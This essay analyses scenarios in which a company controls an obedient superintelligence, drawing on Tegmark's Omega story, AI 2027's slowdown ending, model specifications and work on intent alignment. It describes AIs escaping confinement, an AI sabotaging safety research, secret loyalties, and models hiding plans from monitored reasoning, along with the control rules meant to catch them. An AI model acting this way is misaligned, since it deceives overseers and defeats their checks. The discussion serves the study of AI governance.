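# Futures in which superintelligence obeys the company that built it

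## What it means for a superintelligence to serve the company that built it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, including strategy, persuasion and AI research itself. No company has built one yet. Most writing on the dangers of such a system concerns loss of control, in which the system pursues goals of its own and people cannot stop it. A smaller body of work considers a system that does what its developer, a private company, wants. The few people who run that company would then direct the most powerful technology in the world.

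*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how societies might get ready for very fast AI progress, argues that a good future depends on more than getting superintelligence to obey. It disputes the common all-or-nothing view, in which failure leaves humanity permanently without power and success provides a tool that solves all the remaining problems. One of the challenges it lists is "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over a few years, similarly warns that a small group that aligned superintelligent AIs to its own goals could gain control over humanity's future. The group would then no longer have to obey the law or listen to the public or even its former allies.

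### Intent alignment

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. He gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The person or group whose wishes the AI serves is called its principal.

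Christiano counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, even if it sometimes fails. His model is a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. The assistant may misread an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still be aligned, because these mistakes come from ignorance and not from bad motives. Learning more about the employer's tastes would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI can also be badly wrong about ethics, for the same reason.

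The definition puts no limit on what the principal may want, so an intent-aligned system is only as good as its principal's wishes. A system that tries to run a good hospital for a conscientious director is intent-aligned, and one that tries to bring about a dictatorship for an aspiring dictator is equally so.

A very capable assistant might improve those wishes to some extent. An AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense also tries to help its principal work out what they want, and a superintelligence could tell a well-meaning leader that a favourite plan would backfire. But this mostly helps people who are confused about means, and does little to change the aims of someone who has thought the matter over and wants to stay in charge. A person who gains enormous power within a few months may also start to want things they never wanted before, and an aligned system would follow the new wishes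 as readily as the old ones.

### Two agency problems

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person acts for another and their interests differ. A summary published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, uses the example of a house buyer who hires an agent to view properties and negotiate. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent really looked at, and the agent, who will never live in the house, mainly wants the fee. Shareholders have the same problem with their company's managers, which is one reason companies pay managers partly in stock.

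The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that building a superintelligence creates two such problems. The first is that the project's sponsor needs the engineers to act in the sponsor's interest. This problem arises mainly during development, and it has familiar remedies, such as background checks, records of every change to the code, and several independent monitors. These take time and money, and a project in a close race may skimp on them. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is that the project needs the machine to act in the project's interest. The familiar remedies fail here. A trial period, for example, reveals little about a system that can plan ahead, because the system may behave well in tests in order to pass them. Bostrom's alternatives are to limit what the machine can do or to shape its goals, and the developers have to manage one or the other before the machine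 becomes superintelligent.

Suppose they succeed completely, and the machine tries to do what its principal wants. The people who train it can still choose who that principal is, so the sponsor's problem remains, with higher stakes. A disloyal insider at an ordinary software company can leak code or sabotage a product, but one here might redirect a superintelligence. The usual remedies also become weaker, because they depend on people watching other people. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional company where AIs do most of the research and few people remain to notice anything suspicious.

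Both of Bostrom's problems are also defined from the sponsor's point of view. A sponsor who controls the engineers, who in turn control the machine, has solved both, but may still use the machine against everybody else. The economist Anton Korinek distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups and on society, including harms to people who had no say. Better engineering helps with direct alignment. Failures of social alignment typically come from conflicts between what an individual wants and what the group wants, and Korinek proposes addressing them through governance, both by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and by creating new norms that apply to AI systems directly.

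### Who "the company" is

The instruction to serve the company is ambiguous when the people in the company disagree. Shareholders own it. A board of directors typically appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the business from day to day, and a fairly small team trains the AI and can change its behaviour directly. These people usually want compatible things. But suppose the board is considering whether to dismiss the chief executive, who asks the AI to draft a plan for winning over the directors and to search their email for clues. The chief executive speaks for the company on most matters, but the board can overrule the chief executive, so the instruction to serve the company does not determine what the AI should do.

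AI companies have begun to state in writing how their AI should behave and whose instructions take priority. Such a document is called a model specification or, at some companies, a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. Training can lag behind revisions of the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and never covers every situation, so writing a specification does not solve the control problem.

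A specification can also treat the company as a procedure, so that no particular person speaks for it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the specification Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic has the highest standing among them, but only its official processes determine what counts as its decision, and insiders who try to bypass those processes lose their claim to Claude's cooperation. This handles a rogue employee fairly well, but it is less clear how it handles a chief executive who dominates the official process or has the text rewritten. If an AI's principal is a text, whoever can amend the text is in effect the principal, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not address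 who is in charge of changes to the document or who has to approve them.

A specification constrains only the models that a developer trains to follow it. A helpful-only model, for example, lacks the training that makes an AI system refuse harmful requests. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep one, such as measuring what a model could do for a criminal who got around its refusals. A chief executive with private access to it would have an extremely able assistant that never objects. Askell and colleagues wrote their document for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and mention that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so readers cannot infer from the published text how every model inside the company behaves. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to require every sufficiently powerful AI to follow the specification, including those that only the company's own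 staff use.

### An example: the inspection bill

Suppose a legislature will vote in three weeks on a bill that would put government inspectors inside the company, give them access to its training records, and let them halt a training run. The chief executive asks the superintelligence to help defeat the bill. Companies often lobby against bills, so the request does not look sinister.

A system that serves the executive tries to win by identifying undecided legislators, writing to each in the terms most likely to persuade them, and drafting an amendment that would keep inspectors out of the one building that matters. If the executive doesn't want the board to know, the system keeps the board from finding out. Whether it breaks the law depends on whether the executive would mind. If the executive has something to hide from inspectors, the system treats that as another reason to succeed.

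A system that serves the board would first check whether the executive speaks for the company on this question. Directors who consider inspection expensive will probably approve the campaign, and the result then looks much the same from outside. Directors who distrust their chief executive may see the inspectors as useful allies, and they need the system to report that the executive made the request. This gives the board some protection against its manager, but the public benefits only as far as the board wants it to.

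Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described another design on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He would hand work over to AIs that follow the law and the company's rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, rather than to AIs that just follow the chief executive's commands. Such a system would help with testimony, advertisements and registered lobbying, but would refuse to bribe a legislator or lie to a committee. However, legislators wrote the lobbying rules with human lobbyists in mind, so a campaign that sent every legislator a truthful and superhumanly persuasive letter each morning might break no rule. Askell and colleagues try to cover part of this gap by having Claude check whether power is gained through a fair process, stays accountable and is exercised openly. They count concealing material risks from regulators to influence policy as illegitimate,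 which would rule out hiding a bad safety result until after a vote.

The public is in theory the most attractive principal, but it is also the hardest to make sense of. It has no single opinion on the bill, and the bill may be a poor one that exposes the company's secrets to thieves. A system that served the public would have to judge the bill for itself. It might decline to help, send legislators the results that the executive left out, or campaign for the bill against the company that owns it. OpenAI argues against building such a system because benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. That is a fair point, but OpenAI still remains at the top of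 the chain of command.

All four systems might well begin by writing the same memo on the bill's weaknesses, so an outsider who saw only the memo could not tell which system wrote it. They would differ later in what they left out and whom they told.

### Three outcomes

Under stewardship, a company's leaders use their control of superintelligence for the general good. Under quiet entrenchment, they gain lasting control while public institutions seem to work as before. Elections take place and courts sit, but neither affects who makes the decisions. In a seizure of power, company insiders use AI to take over a state by illegitimate means. These three futures can overlap, because stewardship describes what leaders do with their power, while the other two describe how they get it or keep it. For example, a benevolent ruler whom nobody can remove is both a steward and entrenched. Other classifications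 are finer, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve outcomes.

They can also turn into one another. Leaders who mean well might defeat the inspection bill because they believe, perhaps correctly, that inspectors would delay a cure for cancer. But without inspectors, nobody is in a position to stop them if their aims change or a successor has different ones. The leaders are then entrenched, even if no one intended it. A seizure becomes likely when something such as a court order or a lost election threatens the arrangement and the leaders realize they can ignore it. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the chief executive could probably mount a military coup through flaws hidden in autonomous weapons, but does not because influence behind the scenes is enough. People who took power illegitimately may also go on to govern generously, but those they govern would then depend on that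 generosity continuing.

### Four assumptions, and what a scenario can show

Stories in which a company's leaders end up in command of the world through an obedient superintelligence rest on four assumptions:

- Alignment works, so the superintelligence tries to do what its principal wants.
- One company leads by so much that no rival's AI can hold it back.
- Nobody inside the company can stop its leaders.
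- Nobody outside the company can stop them.

If alignment fails, the leaders only appear to be in command, and the scenario becomes an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project points out that obedience and takeover look basically identical from the outside, since an AI might exploit an ambitious chief executive for years before turning on them. Its scenario also requires that developers can give an AI the goals they intend but cannot confidently check which goals it has. If they could check, someone would discover the AI's secret loyalty, its undisclosed tendency to advance one person's interests. The group concedes that these requirements are in tension, because developers who cannot tell what an AI's goals are will struggle to know that they instilled the right ones.

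The other three assumptions are less independent than they appear in the list. Fines and court orders restrain a company because it needs customers, suppliers and the goodwill of the police, so a lead large enough to let it manage without them would weaken these outside checks considerably. Checks inside the company can weaken in a similar way. Askell and colleagues note that people who grabbed power in the past needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could do the work of those who might have refused.

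Writers on AI often examine such assumptions through scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five and states the assumptions behind each. The scenarios differ in, among other things, whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build advanced AI. The think tank offers them as starting points for planning, which policymakers can use to stress-test their policies. Working through a scenario step by step can show whether its assumptions are consistent with each other and where a given safeguard would interrupt it. For example, a rule that two people must approve any change to the monitoring system would interrupt a scenario at the point where one person tries to switch the monitoring off.

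A scenario cannot establish how likely its ending is. Each added detail tends to make a story more convincing but less likely to come true as told, because one more thing has to happen. Readers may also take away too specific a picture of the danger. The AI Futures Project says any resemblance between the chief executive in its scenario and real people is coincidental, and it warns policymakers not to anchor too heavily on that one character. A head of state or a small group could also attempt a takeover, and a takeover could go ahead even if the AI had no hidden loyalty.

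## A company team that takes over the world to improve it: Tegmark's Omega story

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI, opens with a story in which a company's researchers secretly build a superintelligence and use it to take over the world, apparently for everybody's good. Nautilus magazine reprinted most of the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The story is a good test case for stewardship because Tegmark gives the team nearly every advantage that well-meaning rulers could want.

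### From a locked room to a world government

The Omega Team works inside a larger company whose other employees see its members as harmless dreamers. The chief executive picked them for idealism and ambition as well as talent. They believe that if they do not build general AI first, someone less idealistic will. Many physicists justified joining the Manhattan Project in the same way. The team's system, Prometheus, is at first good only at programming AI systems. On a Friday morning, while their families think they are on a company retreat, the team members set it to work redesigning itself. By two in the afternoon they have a fifth version, which far exceeds their benchmarks.

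They then need money that the finance department doesn't know about. Prometheus writes small programs that do piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio. The programs work under thousands of false identities, and every dollar the team spends on rented computing brings in more than two. The team's money doubles every eight hours until earnings reach about $1 million a day, the most the team can earn without attracting attention.

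The Omegas sell films because they are safer than computer games. Games would pay better, but they run on customers' own machines, and the team's security specialist does not trust code written by Prometheus outside a sealed environment. The Omegas watch their first animated feature on Sunday night and open a streaming site the following Friday, charging 49 cents an episode. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months, rivaling the largest media companies in the world. The cover story is that independent producers in places like Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk supply the films. When commentators guess that a powerful AI is behind them, the Omegas pay for a disinformation campaign.

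Next, the Omegas hire leading scientists and engineers at several sites to develop new technology. They give them research reports written by Prometheus but say that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. Start-ups around the world announce better batteries, cheap solar panels and a cancer drug, while lawyers conceal that one group controls all the companies. Within two years the engineers are also making the world's best computer hardware, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus.

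Meanwhile, the Omegas have launched free, ad-free news channels that lose money on purpose. The journalism is good, especially the local investigations. In divided countries, each political camp gets its own channel, which appears to be separately owned. The channels comply with government censorship, under the internal motto "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Prometheus also advises on whom to bribe. After about two years, when audiences trust these channels more than any others, the Omegas start using them for persuasion. Documentaries soften old national hatreds, films dramatise nuclear war, and online courses show viewers a series of videos that gradually shift their opinions.

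Support grows for a programme with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Its hidden purpose is to erode every existing power structure. Most of the policies weaken states, and democracy helps because the Omegas' business empire can influence who wins elections. Parties that adopt the programme run candidates selected by Prometheus and win landslides in one country after another. A group of Omega companies then founds a charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget grows far larger than those of all governments combined. The charity gradually becomes a world government. Carefully organised coups and uprisings remove the few rulers who resist and refuse bribes.

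### Why most people consent

Most people in the story are better off. Robots gradually replace most workers in industries such as farming, retail and transport, but the Omega companies rehire many of them for community projects, from caregiving in rich regions to schools and clinics in poor ones. Wars become rarer. Polls consistently find that most voters think their lives are improving. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 percent of global income, so the companies could win its votes by sharing a modest part of their profits.

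The losers include arms manufacturers, older media companies and people whose pensions depend on a falling stock market. They never agree on what to demand. The new parties have taken the political right's slogans, the left likes the military cuts and the fall in poverty, and the failing industries are competing with each other for the same bailout money.

Voters know that the services are good, but not that the same few people own the rival news channels, that a machine chose the candidates, or that a superintelligence exists. Someone who votes for lower taxes after watching a documentary has consented only to lower taxes. Nobody has asked voters whether the Omegas should rule, so this is already quiet entrenchment, whatever the Omegas intend.

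### What has to go right

The plan works only if nobody on the team leaks, quarrels or sells out for several years, while their business grows to cover much of the world economy. Thousands of employees can work without knowing the plan, but every Omega knows enough to end it with one phone call.

The plan also needs a machine that obeys, but the Omegas do not know what Prometheus wants, so they rely on confinement. The main system has no internet connection and communicates only by sending messages and documents to a single computer. The piecework programs run inside sealed virtual machines, and the Omegas wipe the memory after each task. Tegmark calls escape "highly likely" because even an ordinary reader can spot holes in the security. For example, Prometheus produces far more documents than the team could check. A version of the story about a truly obedient superintelligence would have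 to replace confinement with working intent alignment. The takeover would then go faster, since in Tegmark's version the Omegas limit themselves to technology that people can understand and build.

The team's plan works only if governments don't notice it. Tegmark describes a variant in which armed federal agents raid the headquarters, arrest the team and take Prometheus for the state. The raiders might even be working for a foreign government or a competitor. Even a well-intentioned chief executive may therefore never get to decide how Prometheus is used.

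Finally, no rival can be close behind. In his review *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson identifies the book's core as a future in which AI systems quickly redesign their own software. Tegmark himself says that if self-improvement took years or decades, it would more likely leave several powers in balance. He places the Omega story at the fastest and most dramatic end of the range and doesn't claim that it is likely. He studies it because he thinks people should take precautions against such a takeover unless they can convince themselves that it is extremely unlikely.

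### The police state, and Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The story ends with the Alliance in charge, leaving open what the Omegas planned to do. In the fourth chapter, Tegmark says he doesn't know, then imagines that the chief executive secretly had aims like Hitler's or Stalin's all along. In this scenario, Prometheus reads every message, listens to every call and tracks almost everyone's location. The government makes people wear a "security bracelet", supposedly to fight crime and help in medical emergencies. The bracelet uploads their conversations, punishes minor offences with electric shocks or paralysing drugs, and injects a lethal toxin if the wearer tries to remove it. Human police might refuse an order to murder an entire group of people, but this system would carry it out. Tegmark thinks overthrowing such a state would be virtually impossible.

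This version can begin where the first one ends. The free news channels, clinics and peace campaigns would look the same to the public under either chief executive, and possibly to the rest of the Omega Team.

Tegmark's next chapter describes twelve long-run outcomes, which Conn (2017) lists in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights |
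| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian utopia | People live in peace with no private property and a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence does little except stop anyone from building another |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier and lets them feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill |
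| Conquerors | AIs take control and get rid of humanity |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence |
| Reversion | Humanity goes back to a pre-technological way of life |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds a superintelligence |

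The Omega story leads to the "enslaved god" outcome on Tegmark's list if Prometheus neither escapes nor is freed. The police state version resembles "1984", but it is also an enslaved god outcome because its rulers use a superintelligence. The kindest and cruellest versions of the story are therefore the same outcome on the list, and differ only in who gives the orders. If the Omegas learn how to make Prometheus want a flourishing human society and then hand over control, the result is the "benevolent dictator", or the "protector god" if Prometheus then hides its existence.

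### A smaller takeover: the pivotal act

The Omegas act because someone worse will otherwise get there first, and AI safety research has a similar idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term "pivotal act". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the definition as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, according to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, researchers used the term for good events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make this much more likely. The standard example is a laboratory that builds the first safe general AI and uses it to stop everybody else from building an unsafe one.

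The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the argument in order to refute it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Its proponents reason that general AI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to succeed lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build a version that kills everyone. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware, for example with drones carrying small electromagnetic weapons. Critch had heard this from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He largely accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the laboratory does not have to act alone. He thinks it will probably have other surprising capabilities well before it has general AI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

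Critch also argues that the plan does damage before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that means to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop cooperating with it, and its own staff start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rival laboratories hear about the plan from people who leave, so they race harder and fear for their physical safety. Critch objects to AI laboratories planning how to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but not to humanity having a way to do it. A follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends spreading the change over many people and institutions.

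The Omegas avoid most of these costs by telling nobody, which a laboratory with ordinary staff turnover could hardly manage for long.

Defenders of pivotal acts mostly doubt that the alternative would work. One reader replied to Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people who favour acting alone have given up on persuading bodies like the United Nations. Yudkowsky, quoted in Critch's follow-up, argues that gentler measures are too weak. He says an AI that posted scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. The dispute is largely about how governments respond to evidence, and a laboratory can test Critch's answer without first building a weapon.

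### Whether the builders mean well

Any case for stewardship starts with the rulers' intentions. The Omegas can argue that somebody is going to build superintelligence, and that a team chosen for its commitment to humanity is a better bet than whoever comes second. That would be a strong argument if outsiders could confirm the team's commitment. But every team in a race can make the same argument against its rivals, including the teams the Omegas are supposed to keep from winning.

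The argument also stops applying once no rival is close. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that someone who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler should want to quit once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb. Tegmark describes no competing project that comes close to Prometheus, yet the Omegas continue for years and never reconsider.

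Another problem is who would attempt a takeover. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. The chief executive screened the Omegas for idealism but faced no such screening. The Omegas' conduct adds to the concern, since they deceive their own employees, bribe officials and arrange coups. They may have done all of it for good reasons, but people with bad motives would say the same.

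### Whether power changes them

Davidson also gives the best reason for optimism about people who already rule, which is that much cruelty is a means to an end. A leader who is safe from challengers and has unlimited material wealth gains little by mistreating anyone, and might behave better after the takeover than during it.

Tegmark cites Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's post argues more specifically that past conquerors were sometimes decent because they needed other people's cooperation. Hitler, for example, protected an inner circle that he depended on. A ruler who could replace anyone with a machine would not need their cooperation. So security removes one motive for cruelty and one for decency, and which matters more depends on the ruler's character, which power might change.

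The Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty* describes a study of economic growth in 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. Slower growth than in democracies was concentrated in autocracies built around one person. Autocracies with established parties, legislatures or military constraints grew about as fast as democracies. Growth is a poor measure of how kindly a government treats people, but the pattern suggests that constraints on a ruler matter even without free elections. The Omegas remove every outside constraint and keep only whatever restraint they exert on each other.

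Tegmark also worries that noble goals can drift into terrible ones within a few generations. A single leader is efficient but makes succession risky. A leadership closed to new ideas cannot learn, but an open one gives outsiders, including the AI, a way to change its values. Most organisations fall apart within years or decades. The Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years, but critics accuse it of changing both too much and too little.

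### Whether they know what is good for others

Rulers of the past were often badly informed, but the Omegas are advised by Prometheus, a superintelligence that can rank aid projects by benefit per dollar and work out which jobs would suit a particular town. If dictators fail mainly through ignorance, such an adviser removes much of the problem.

It does less to resolve disagreements about values. People who know all the same facts still disagree about taxes, welfare and borders, and the Omegas chose their positions on these questions because those positions weaken states. Their popularity is weak evidence that they are right. Where the Omegas own the most trusted channels, polls partly measure how well their persuasion worked, so they can't reliably show the Omegas when they are wrong.

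People also tend to give autocrats credit for success that had other causes. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It found that autocrats with good effects on growth appeared no more often than chance would predict, while harmful ones were common. Quartz's *Data proves it* mentions Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Paul Kagame of Rwanda as leaders whose reputations the result calls into question. An earlier paper, *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that growth varies far more within one leader's time in office than between leaders, so a run of good years is weak evidence about the leader. None of these autocrats had a superintelligence, which might well have improved their economic policy. But the public would still tend to credit the ruler, and the Omegas would probably credit themselves too.

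### Whether they hand power back

Temporary rule is much easier to defend than permanent rule. A pivotal act is in principle a single intervention, after which the laboratory could return to its ordinary work. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which humanity could keep it, choose a different model or end the arrangement. Human stewards could accept a similar limit, and if alignment works, they could train their AI to stop obeying them on a certain date.

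However, anyone able to train the AI to stop can also train it to carry on, so the promise depends on the people who made it. The emergency may also last longer than planned, because knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI does not disappear. A laboratory that has destroyed its rivals' chips has to keep watching for new ones, which begins to look like government. In the Omega story there is also nobody left to hand power back to, because the Omegas have spent years making the remaining national governments irrelevant and choosing the people who run them. If the Omegas handed control to Prometheus, as in Tegmark's benevolent dictator outcome, they would give up power without returning it to those who held it before.

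### Whether rule by a few people is better than rule by AI

Davidson doubts that human rulers are always preferable to a machine that has escaped human control, an assumption that even people who distrust the Omegas may make. He starts with the average case, where he expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful and honest and can monitor it far more closely than any society monitors its members.

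But a person or AI that seizes the world would not be average. If an AI does so, its developers' alignment methods have failed at least in part, and the failure could be very bad because AI values are harder to predict than human ones. Davidson answers that training might give an AI fairly good values even if it fails to make the AI cooperative. A human who takes over has probably been selected for ruthlessness, and is more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful. Humans are also more prone to catastrophic blunders. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He concedes that training increasingly consists of automated tasks that reward success and have little to do with kindness, which could produce systems that use the future for things of almost no value to people.

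LessWrong readers challenged him most on extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that has escaped control has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead it to kill everyone as a side effect. Another answered that no human has ever held enough power to test this, and that an unconstrained Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The first replied that even then the survivors might one day recover, which would be impossible after extinction.

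This last point seems the strongest argument for human rule, but it suggests only that people would be protected from the worst outcome. Davidson's point about competence matters less for the Omegas, because he allows that a human who followed AI advice could avoid the blunders. His point about character fully applies to them. There is also less hope of recovery than under earlier tyrannies, because those depended on soldiers, who could change sides, rather than on security bracelets.

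## A committee of executives and officials: the slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an obedient superintelligence controlled by a larger and more quarrelsome group than Tegmark's Omegas, who answer to nobody outside their team. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by a few months and uses AI to speed up its own research. The story splits in October 2027. In one ending, the company races ahead and loses control of its AI, which wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, it slows down and gets its AI to obey, and a committee of company executives and government officials ends up in command of a superintelligence.

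The dates are less firm than the title suggests. In a November 2025 note in the web edition of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was the single year it had thought most likely for general AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in July 2026 that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

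The slowdown ending is a borderline case of a superintelligence that obeys its developer, because the company shares command with the government. Executives hold roughly half the seats on the committee, and officials, including the President, hold the rest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses the case in which the government controls development directly. The main problem then would be restraining the state, whereas executives and officials on a shared committee can restrain each other.

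### From a leaked memo to a merger

OpenBrain's most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it treats the honesty rules in the company's specification as a nuisance. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful, expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

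The committee has to decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4. The evidence against the system is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the other ending, two members vote differently, the committee decides 6–4 to carry on, and humanity does not survive.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated older copies of the system. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English that people can read. This makes it much less capable, speeding up AI research about 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute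 (MIRI), doubts that the company would get this far. He argues in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that Agent-4 would foresee the risk of a shutdown and escape from its data centres first.

OpenBrain loses most of its lead over DeepCent in the slowdown, so it needs more computing power. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the five next-largest American AI companies shut down their general AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. The other companies' leaders could go to court or hold out for enormous payments, but they accept token payments because the deal brings them into the merged project. People who have thought less about superintelligence get titles that will matter little a few months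 later.

The merger removes the American rivals that could have restrained OpenBrain from outside. The rivals' chief executives can still restrain it, but only as members of its leadership.

### Why nobody seizes power in November 2027

The leaders now have to consider whose orders an aligned superintelligence would follow. The specification is vague, but it seems to put company leadership at the top of the chain of command. A few people in the group fantasise about taking over the world, although they don't put it that way even to themselves. An executive might think that the President will soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, and that the company must act first. The President might think that nobody voted for the chief executive, and that an executive order would restore democratic authority until someone works out a longer-term arrangement. Each can regard his own takeover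 as a defence against the other's. The scenario cites 2017 emails in which OpenAI's founders argued about a possible AI dictatorship.

A small group of executives and security staff could take control by hiding instructions in the AIs' specification that make the AIs loyal to the group. People would then gradually build these AIs into everything.

AI 2027 gives several reasons why nobody tries to make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. Some of the people who could do it have a conscience. Others fear betrayal, either by allies who lose their nerve or by the AIs. They would also have to deceive the alignment researchers, who are trying to save everyone's lives, including those of the people deceiving them. And because Safer-1 reasons in readable English, anyone who checks its reasoning for signs of scheming would probably notice a hidden loyalty too. In a later story from the same group,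 a chief executive does try, and succeeds.

The readable reasoning is lost with Safer-3, which OpenBrain is using by February 2028. Its design is more advanced and people can't follow its thinking directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to check it. By April, AIs have written most of the safety case for Safer-4, the first superintelligence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that people in the industry expected readable reasoning to disappear within a few years because writing thoughts out in English seems inefficient.

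Harms raises a different problem with it. OpenBrain gets to Safer-2 by training many models, reading their written reasoning and changing the training whenever it finds bad intentions. This selects strongly for models that seem safe, which could include models that have learned to leave their plans out of that reasoning.

The would-be usurpers also come to fear their allies less, because better AIs can replace the accomplices who might have talked. They decide to wait for a better opportunity. In the meantime they accept rules, partly because the rules also bind the colleagues they distrust.

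### The committee's four rules

Any change to the specification now needs approval from the full committee of five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten government officials. This stops any one member from quietly rewriting the specification to become the principal.

The committee also decides that the AIs will obey project leaders over other staff, and its own formal orders over those of any individual leader. For example, if the committee has ordered the AI to share a report with the President and the chief executive tells it to withhold the report, the AI shares it. The ranking does not cover conflicting orders from two leaders when the committee has not yet taken a position.

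Another rule is that AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Without it, a chief executive could get around the specification by telling an obedient AI to make the next generation secretly and wholeheartedly loyal to the chief executive. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so a law-abiding AI might still do it. They compare it to an official changing the hiring process to favour loyalists, except that AIs could be more reliably loyal than any person.

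Finally, all members of the committee, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, except consumers' conversations, which are exempt for privacy. This is meant to keep members from getting superintelligent help in plotting against each other. They can still plot on their own, but they can't consult the models about it without leaving a record. The exemption for consumers matters little here because the public can't use the most powerful models yet.

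The rules depend on one another. Without the logs, members would struggle to find out that someone had given the AI an unapproved order. Without joint control of the specification, someone could delete the other rules.

No human staff could read the logs in full. By February 2028 OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, so committee members have to leave most of the reading to their AI assistants. These assistants are presumably versions of the same model. If someone had given that model a hidden loyalty, it would affect the assistants meant to detect it. Kokotajlo has warned about this kind of concentration, telling 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best AIs, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. In the story, the American side has little more than one such mind after the merger.

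### Campaign advice in the 2028 election

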